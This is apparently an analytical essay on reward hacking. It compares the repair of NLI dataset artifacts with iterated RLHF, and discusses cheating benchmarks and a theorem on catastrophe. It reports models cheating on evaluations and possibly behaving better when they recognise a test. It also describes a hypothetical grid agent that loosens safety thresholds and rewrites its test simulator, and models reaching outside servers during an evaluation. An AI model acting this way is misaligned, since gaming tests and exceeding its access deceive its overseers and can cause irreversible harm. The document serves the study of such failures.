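Developers who train a policy can watch its reward rise, compare that reward with a second score, read any output and return to an earlier version of the policy. Nobody had a comparable record of how SNLI's crowd workers wrote their sentences, so in this respect reward exploits should be easier to catch than dataset artifacts were.

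Three separate groups could find the leak in SNLI because the dataset was public. But people outside an AI company usually don't have its reward model, preference data or training logs. Without the reward model's internal features, they can't run Beigi and colleagues' Auditor. Open reward models and datasets such as Skywork are exceptions, and much of the evidence about biased reward models comes from them.

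Outsiders can still test a finished model's behaviour. In BlueDot's *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench*, an independent tester ran one of METR's tasks ten times with o3 and judged that the model cheated every time. This useful replication required no special access, but OpenAI hides most of o3's reasoning, so the tester had to rely on fragments of it and the record of what the model did.

Companies sometimes let outside evaluators test a model before release. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, and Forkast reports that the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated before. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models, but only on publicly released ones. An evaluator with access to a model, even early access, can find cheating on tasks, but must also know what the training reward was to diagnose a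 flaw in it.

### Gray Swan's benchmark

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan published an independent comparison of how often leading models cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%. Three other OpenAI models came next, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, both at 4.1%. Models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot had double-digit rates. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

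Because all of the models faced the same scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% means that some developers either avoided teaching these habits or trained them out. The low rates also show that training capable agents doesn't have to lead to cheating at the levels METR saw on some tasks in 2025.

Gray Swan has commercial ties to several of the companies it ranks. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among Gray Swan's customers, and Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Its customers appear at both ends of the ranking, which is mildly reassuring.

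A low average can hide frequent cheating in a single scenario. If all 25 scenarios count equally, a model that cheated in every run of one and never in the others would score 4%, almost the same as the two Claude models. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario. METR saw this kind of concentration in o3, which rarely cheated on most tasks but cheated in every run of one.

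Gray Swan's report argues that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day, and that developers should aim for a cheating rate very close to zero. Even if an agent has only a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, independent of the others, it has about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 opportunities. At 4.1%, the chance is about 98%.

If the 25 scenarios were a random sample of the loopholes that agents encounter, a model that exploited none of them in any run could still exploit up to 11% of loopholes in general, at the 95% confidence level, because $0.89^{25}\approx0.05$. More runs of the same scenarios would not reduce that figure. The scenarios are also not a random sample, because a benchmark's designers can include only loopholes they have thought of. In Thaman's separate benchmark, two Claude models that used no exploits on the standard tasks used some on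 harder versions with the same loopholes.

Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. In September 2026, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model in the same series, to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. In the amendment, OpenAI tells readers to weigh the results alongside evidence that the model can recognise evaluations.

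A low rate of cheating also doesn't show why a model refrains from it. OpenAI separately studies reward-seeking, the tendency to pursue whatever a grader rewards, and compares it to a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. A reward-seeking model could behave honestly wherever it expected the grader to catch cheating. On Gray Swan's scenarios it would look the same as a model that had learned the intended task, just as a shortcut and real inference scored the same on most of SNLI.

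## Repairing the flaw and training again

NLP researchers repaired flawed datasets by deleting examples, reweighting them or collecting harder ones, then trained new classifiers on the result. In iterated RLHF, developers label the current policy's outputs, refit the reward model and train the policy against the new version. They also have to choose whether to restart from the reference policy each time or continue from a policy that has already learned to exploit the previous reward model.

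### Deleting and reweighting examples

Gururangan and colleagues warned that repairing SNLI by deleting the examples whose wording reveals their labels can replace one artifact with another. If researchers delete every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in entailed and neutral hypotheses, and a model can learn that "no" rules out a contradiction.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, measured how lopsided such cues are. In SNLI's training set, 95.8% of hypotheses that begin with "No" are contradictions. Out of 1,000 such hypotheses, 42 would have one of the other two labels. If those 42 were split evenly, balancing all three labels would mean keeping 21 contradictions and discarding 937.

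Gururangan and colleagues preferred balancing the dataset to deleting its easy examples, partly because models can also learn real inferences from those examples, such as that a dog is an animal. They suggested changing the instructions to crowd workers, or having a program flag examples that seem to follow an overused pattern.

To see what a model loses when training examples are deleted, Liu and colleagues collected patterns of up to three words that predicted a label in SNLI. They deleted every training example that contained a pattern above a chosen strength, then trained new models on the rest. Every pattern in their easy test examples points to the right label, and every pattern in their hard ones points to a wrong label. The table shows the accuracy of ESIM, one of the models that Gururangan and colleagues had tested.

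| Patterns deleted | Training data left | All | Easy | Hard | Hard, after random deletion of as much data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% | – |
| Over 80% predictive | 67.4% | 86.2% | 92.1% | 70.9% | 67.9% |
| Over 70% | 43.8% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% | 64.2% |
| Over 60% | 19.8% | 78.6% | 79.4% | 63.6% | 62.2% |
| Over 50% | 4.0% | 65.3% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 48.9% |

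Mild deletion raised accuracy on the hard examples by 2.7 points but lowered overall accuracy by 1.4 points. The strictest deletion nearly closed the gap between easy and hard examples, but mainly by making the model worse at the easy ones. Its accuracy on the hard examples was 14 points lower than with no deletion. Removing the patterns helped more than removing the same number of examples at random, but the deleted examples were also useful training data.

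Reweighting keeps every example. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, gave each example the weight

$$w=\frac{1}{P(y\mid h)},$$

where $P(y\mid h)$ is the probability of the correct label $y$ given the hypothesis $h$ alone. Suppose that 1,000 similar hypotheses include 950 contradictions, 25 entailments and 25 neutral sentences. Each contradiction gets a weight of about 1.05 and each of the others a weight of 40, so every label has a total weight of 1,000. The hypothesis then carries no information about the label. They prove that training with these weights is equivalent to training on data in which the artifacts are balanced.

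The proof assumes the true probabilities are known, but Zhang and colleagues had to estimate them with BERT. When a probability is near zero, a small error in the estimate greatly changes the weight. A hypothesis-only model trained on the reweighted MultiNLI data had an AUC of 0.443, where guessing gives 0.5. The cues had become slightly misleading, much as "no" does after someone deletes the contradictions.

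Capping the largest weights brought the hypothesis-only models close to the accuracy of guessing, but it also lowered DIIN's score on SNLI from 87.0% to 78.9%, although DIIN gained 1.6 points on the hard examples. When trained on MultiNLI instead, DIIN lost 9.5 points overall and 4 points on the hard examples. The clearest benefit was on JOCI, a dataset that other researchers had built differently, where the MultiNLI-trained model improved from 41.2% to 48.6%. Zhang and colleagues could not say whether the artifacts should be absent or are partly a natural feature of language.

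### How much balance is enough

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, take the strict view. They argue that in complex language tasks, every correlation between a simple feature and a label is spurious. For NLI with three equally common labels, this means that for every word $x_i$ and label $y$,

$$p(y\mid x_i)=\tfrac13.$$

The argument is that no word determines the answer without its context. For example, "The woman is not taking money" contradicts a premise in which she is selling bamboo sticks but follows from one in which she is giving them all away.

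Gardner and colleagues also show that realistic datasets depart further from this standard as they grow, and derive a statistical test for artifacts. An ordinary significance test illustrates the effect of size. If a word appears in 100 hypotheses and 40 are contradictions, the excess over one third is 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. With the same 40% share among 10,000 hypotheses, the excess is 14 standard errors. Collecting more data reduces chance variation but does not change the writers' habits.

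One remedy they analyse is to edit an example slightly so that its label changes. Most of the example's words then appear once under each label. The counterfactual pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues added to reward-model training use the same idea.

Roy Schwartz and Gabriel Stanovsky question the whole approach in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), arguing that too little balancing is bound to leave spurious correlations in the data, while too much discards meaningful signal. The code words that Feng and colleagues added to SNLI illustrate the first problem, since each word was perfectly balanced across the labels, but each pair of words revealed the label. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs, and SNLI has only about 550,000 training examples to balance them with.

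Balancing word pairs would still leave combinations of three words that could predict the label, and so on up to whole examples. If whole examples were balanced, nothing would predict the label, so a model would have nothing to learn. Before that point, balancing starts to remove real knowledge, such as the fact that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* therefore also asks whether balancing is desirable at all.

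Developers can't fix a reward model by making its reward independent of every simple feature, because people do care about some of those features, such as an answer's structure, which is sometimes a reason to prefer it.

### SWAG and HellaSwag

Researchers can screen out cues while building a new dataset instead of repairing an old one. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) did this in *SWAG*, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Each question gives the start of a video caption and four possible endings. One is usually the caption's real ending, and a language model wrote the other three. In one example, a woman takes a seat at a piano, and the right answer is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys.

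Their method, adversarial filtering, has five steps:

1. A language model writes 1,023 candidate wrong endings for each caption, and the program assigns a few of them to the question.
2. The program randomly puts 80% of the questions in a training set and 20% in a test set.
3. It trains a classifier on the training set to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test set, it replaces generated endings that the classifier spots easily with candidates that the classifier finds more convincing.
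5. It repeats the last three steps with new splits until the classifier stops doing much better than chance.

The classifier combined four simple models based on stylistic features such as length and word choice. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then checked the questions. The best language model the researchers tested scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for people. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, because the filter had used only stylistic features.

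BERT appeared about two months later and scored 86.7%. In the follow-up paper, *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that it had mostly learned to recognise machine-written text. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, without the start of the caption. Shuffling the words in each ending lowered its score by less than 10 points. With both changes it scored 60.4%, higher than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions.

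Better filtering alone would not have fixed SWAG. When the researchers reran the filter with BERT as the classifier, its accuracy never fell below about 75%, because every candidate ending from the old language model had traces that BERT could detect. They also needed a better model to generate the endings, so they used OpenAI's GPT to generate them and BERT to filter them. The resulting dataset, HellaSwag, has 70,000 questions based on video captions and how-to articles.

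| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 25% |
| ESIM with ELMo, the best model before BERT | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT | 86.7% | 47.3% |
| People | 88% | 95.6% |

A BERT model trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, a new version of the same task, which means little of what it had learned carried over. The score is from 2019, and later language models have done far better.

The filter can also make questions too hard for people. On the video captions, it lowered BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60%. It selected endings that BERT could not distinguish from real ones, and some of them also sounded realistic to people. This is a small case of overoptimization in building a dataset, with BERT's errors as the proxy and bad endings as the goal. Crowd workers replaced the realistic endings over several rounds, which raised human accuracy to 94% but also made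 the questions easier for BERT.

A filtered dataset is also hard mainly for models no stronger than the filter. When Zellers and colleagues filtered the how-to questions with a smaller version of BERT, the larger version scored 63%. They therefore proposed that benchmarks keep evolving, with a new dataset in the same format each time models solve the old one. In their view, the task itself is solved only when researchers can no longer build a version that the best models fail.

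### New examples from people and language models

*Adversarial NLI* (2019) applied this approach to NLI, using people instead of the filter. Writers looked for examples the current model got wrong. After each of three rounds, the researchers trained a new model, set aside a new test set and had people attack the stronger model. The rounds became harder each time. Training on the collected examples also produced the best results at the time on several other NLI benchmarks, which suggests the models had learned more than how to pass the latest attack.

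In this method, the data depends on the model, which makes the method more like RLHF. But people write the examples to try to expose the model's errors, whereas a policy produces whatever the reward model scores highly. Writing these examples also takes more time and money than ordinary annotation, as Liu and colleagues point out in *HypoNLI*.

Language models are a cheaper source of examples, but they can reintroduce the old artifacts. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave language models the same instructions SNLI's crowd workers had received and had them write hypotheses for a third of SNLI's training premises. They then trained naive Bayes, a simple word-based classifier, and a version of BERT on only the hypotheses in each dataset.

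| Who wrote the hypotheses | Naive Bayes | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (SNLI) | 64% | 72% |
| Mistral 7B | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 70B | 85% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 96% |

The sentences written by all three language models revealed the label more than those written by people. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in over a fifth of the contradictions it wrote, more than 10,000 in all. The researchers agreed with 94.3% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI itself, so mislabeling was not the cause.

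GPT-4 also seems to have used some of the same writing strategies as the crowd workers. A BERT classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human ones. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left out filtering, so a careful developer could do better. Still, replacing the crowd workers with GPT-4 while keeping the procedure made the leak worse, six years after researchers had documented it.

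### Four rounds of RLHF

If an RLHF policy has moved to outputs that the reward model overrates, the repair is to label new comparisons of those outputs, which can correct the scores. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well this works over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*.

Their models were small, with 410 million parameters in the policy and 70 million in most of the reward models. A separate reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, standing in for human labellers. In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, the gold model labelled the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the results. They then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Most results average eight repetitions of the whole process.

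When researchers pooled all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy each round, the gap between the proxy and gold reward steadily narrowed. Gold reward also improved, but the gains shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

The largest difference appeared in policies that had moved far from the reference policy. After a single round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. With restarted policies, it stayed positive at that distance by the fourth round, whichever of three ways the researchers used to choose the training labels:

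- pooling every label from every round;
- sampling from all rounds, but keeping the total at the size of one round;
- using only the newest labels.

Pooling worked best, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that more preference data reduces overoptimization. But quantity can't explain the whole improvement. A reward model trained only on the newest labels held up much better in round four than in round one, with no more comparisons. The difference was that the round-four comparisons came from a policy that had already been trained against a reward model.

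Average scores make the repair look more complete than it was. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy had moved far enough from the reference policy. New labels extended the region where the reward model was reliable, but the policy could still move outside it.

Combining reward models from different rounds worked less well than pooling the labels, at least when the reward models were small. With 160 million parameters, two combinations came close, one that averaged the reward models' scores for each output and one that took the lowest score.

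The simulated labels limit what we can conclude about people from these results. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score defined quality, so the study tests only whether new labels correct a reward model's mistakes about unfamiliar outputs. If human labellers consistently prefer flattery, more labels on flattering answers will repeat that preference in every round.

There is also no guarantee that the process will converge. Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as a case of performative prediction that the convergence theorem for repeated retraining does not cover.

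### Restarting and continuing

The policy's starting point in each round made the clearest difference between success and failure. Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the reference policy, continuing from the previous round's policy, and starting from a point between the previous round's starting and final weights.

Restarting the policy each round was the most robust approach. With the same rule for sampling labels, restarted policies improved in every round, while continued policies overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover. The continued policies' average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though they had a newly trained reward model each time. Policies that started from intermediate weights improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized badly did not recover.

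The formula for the ideal policy shows one way an old error can survive a repair. Suppose the first reward model $r_1$ contains a mistake and the second, $r_2$, corrects it. A restarted policy approaches

$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,r_2/\beta},$$

which doesn't depend on $r_1$. But if the policy continues, and the KL penalty now measures distance from the previous policy $\pi_1$, the result is

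$$\pi_2\;\propto\;\pi_1\,e^{\,r_2/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\,(r_1+r_2)/\beta}.$$

If training continues from the first round's policy, the old reward stays in the exponent. In the earlier example, the reward model gives structured answers an unearned 0.64 points, $\beta=0.1$, and the reference policy structures half of its answers. After one round, the policy structures 99.8% of them. If the second reward model is neutral about structure, a policy restarted from the original reference returns to 50%, but the continued one stays at 99.8%. To bring the continued policy back to 50%, the second reward model would have to penalise structure by 0.64 points.

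Developers can avoid this by always measuring the penalty from the original reference policy. The ideal result is then the same wherever training starts, but a continued policy may have trouble reaching it. In the example, the continued policy writes a plain answer only about once in 600 attempts, so training has few chances to reinforce one. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty, and they attribute the failure of continued policies to this kind of loss of variety in the answers.

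The loss of variety also affects the labels. About 500 of every 1,000 pairs of answers from the reference policy would contain one structured and one plain answer, compared with about three of every 1,000 from the trained policy. The new comparisons would therefore give little evidence of whether people prefer structure, which may be another reason why keeping the old labels helped.

Classifiers rarely had this problem because researchers usually trained them from a clean start. For HellaSwag, the filter reloaded BERT's original pretrained weights at every iteration. For *Adversarial NLI*, the researchers trained a new model after each round. A new classifier picks up the old one's reliance on "not" only if the new data also teaches it.

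Even continuing to train the old classifier, rather than starting over, would probably have done less harm than it does in reinforcement learning. Logistic regression on fixed features has no suboptimal local minima, so with enough training it reaches the same predictions from any starting point. Larger networks don't have this guarantee, but a classifier still trains on every example in the repaired dataset, including those its old shortcut gets wrong. A policy in reinforcement learning trains only on what it writes, and it may have stopped writing alternatives to the exploit.

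Developers who restart must repeat the policy's training each time, and they lose any useful skills it gained in earlier rounds. For Wolf and colleagues' small models, four rounds took about 35 hours on one processor, but restarting a leading model takes far more computing. Continuing training instead may become safer as reward models improve. Starting from intermediate weights worked much better with the larger reward models, and Wolf and colleagues expect that it could match restarting with more rounds.

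Restarting from clean weights removes a habit only if nothing brings it back. ChatGPT's mentions of goblins, for example, spread to new versions through fine-tuning data. A developer who restarts also has to check the training data for the habit.

### Catastrophe under a fixed objective

All of these repairs work only if developers can observe a failure and try again. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies what happens when developers can't revise the objective. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective will cause a catastrophe unless its designer supplies an enormous amount of information about what people want.

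Their objectives are consequentialist, meaning they score outcomes and not the actions that lead to them. An outcome here is an entire course of future events. Such an objective is appealing because a designer could reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

The definition of catastrophe rests on two baselines. The first, $V_0$, is the best average result from a policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of people's preferences. For example, a robot with random settings falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second, $\bar V$, is the best average result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. The analysis concerns settings where $\bar V$ is close to zero and far below $V_0$, because skilled pursuit of an arbitrary goal would rearrange the world. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below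 a threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two baselines.

The main theorem requires four conditions:

- The designer fixes the proxy reward before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent then knows the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
- What people want is statistically independent of what the agent can bring about.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent draws from one distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good says nothing about any other.

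Let $p$ be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome it aimed for. Let $\bar\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises an unrelated goal. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least

$$\frac1p\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V+\bar\sigma/2)\big]$$

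bits of information about the true reward, where $\text{Bern}(v)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $v$. The KL divergence grows as good outcomes become rarer. The factor $1/p$ is there because a good outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it. A designer who doesn't know what will be possible has to identify good outcomes for every contingency.

For example, if $V^\dagger=0.5$, $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2=0.01$ and $p$ is one in a billion, the KL divergence is about 2.3 bits, so the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits. One comparison between two outputs supplies at most one bit, and the first release of Skywork contained about 82,000 comparisons. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 290 megabytes, far less than the text a large language model trains on, and some of that text describes what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the requirement could be much larger, because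 specifying one safe outcome could take terabytes and a designer might need to specify millions or billions of them. Whether the requirement is impossible or merely large depends on how rare good outcomes are and how hard each one is to reach.

The fourth condition is the least realistic, since people who dislike one power cut will dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues partly relax it by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The theorem then applies to groups instead of single outcomes, and they argue that $1/p$ could stay just as large. But values must still be independent between groups, so an agent can't learn from one kind of disaster that another kind is bad. The third condition is also doubtful, because people form many of their preferences around things that can happen.

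No existing model meets the second condition. Training stops long before a policy maximises its reward, and most models stop training once people start using them. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the safety of such models to future work.

### What correction changes

Correction removes the first condition, because the designer no longer has to specify everything in advance. Marklund and colleagues note that developers can usually patch a reward function against any particular failure once they know about it, but nobody can list all the failures beforehand. They name continual learning of human preferences as a possible remedy, though the theorem doesn't cover it.

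Their simplest example suggests how much this might help. The example sorts outcomes at random into $1/p$ groups, and the agent can reach the outcomes in only one of them. A designer who doesn't know which group that is has to supply information about all of them. Finding out first reduces this to one group, which with the numbers above cuts the minimum from 2.3 billion bits to 2.3 bits. Iterated RLHF saves information in the same way when developers label only the kinds of output that the current policy produces.

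This saves effort only if developers learn what the agent will do before the result is final. A bad answer in Wolf and colleagues' experiment was text for another model to score, and it harmed no one. Mistakes on SNLI and SWAG were also harmless. At worst, scores were inflated for several years, and researchers could correct them afterwards.

Marklund and colleagues give an example with higher stakes. A coding agent maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for keeping outages low and for passing periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then changes the simulator so its code still passes. Engineers could repair both flaws in the reward after a catastrophic blackout, but that would not undo the blackout.

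A small chance of an irreversible failure adds up over many corrections. Suppose developers must find and repair 100 flaws, each with an independent 1% chance of causing permanent damage when it first appears. They have only a 37% chance of avoiding such damage altogether. If the risk per flaw is 0.1%, their chance rises to 90%. Making each failure less harmful can therefore matter as much as learning quickly from it.

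Restarting training would restore the model's old weights but would not undo changes the model had made outside itself. Developers can guard against lasting changes by testing agents in isolation, reviewing actions before they take effect and keeping the means to reverse them. These precautions can fail. The grid agent altered the simulator that was supposed to test it, and the models in the Hugging Face incident reached another company's servers during an evaluation.

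Developers can also limit how hard the agent optimizes between corrections. Marklund and colleagues prove that, if some uninformed policies are better than others, even a little information about people's preferences can define a proxy that improves on $V_0$, as long as optimization is weak enough. Wolf and colleagues similarly stress early stopping when developers don't restart the policy, since a policy that has overoptimized badly is hard to recover. Developers can't use either result to determine in advance how much optimization is safe for their reward.
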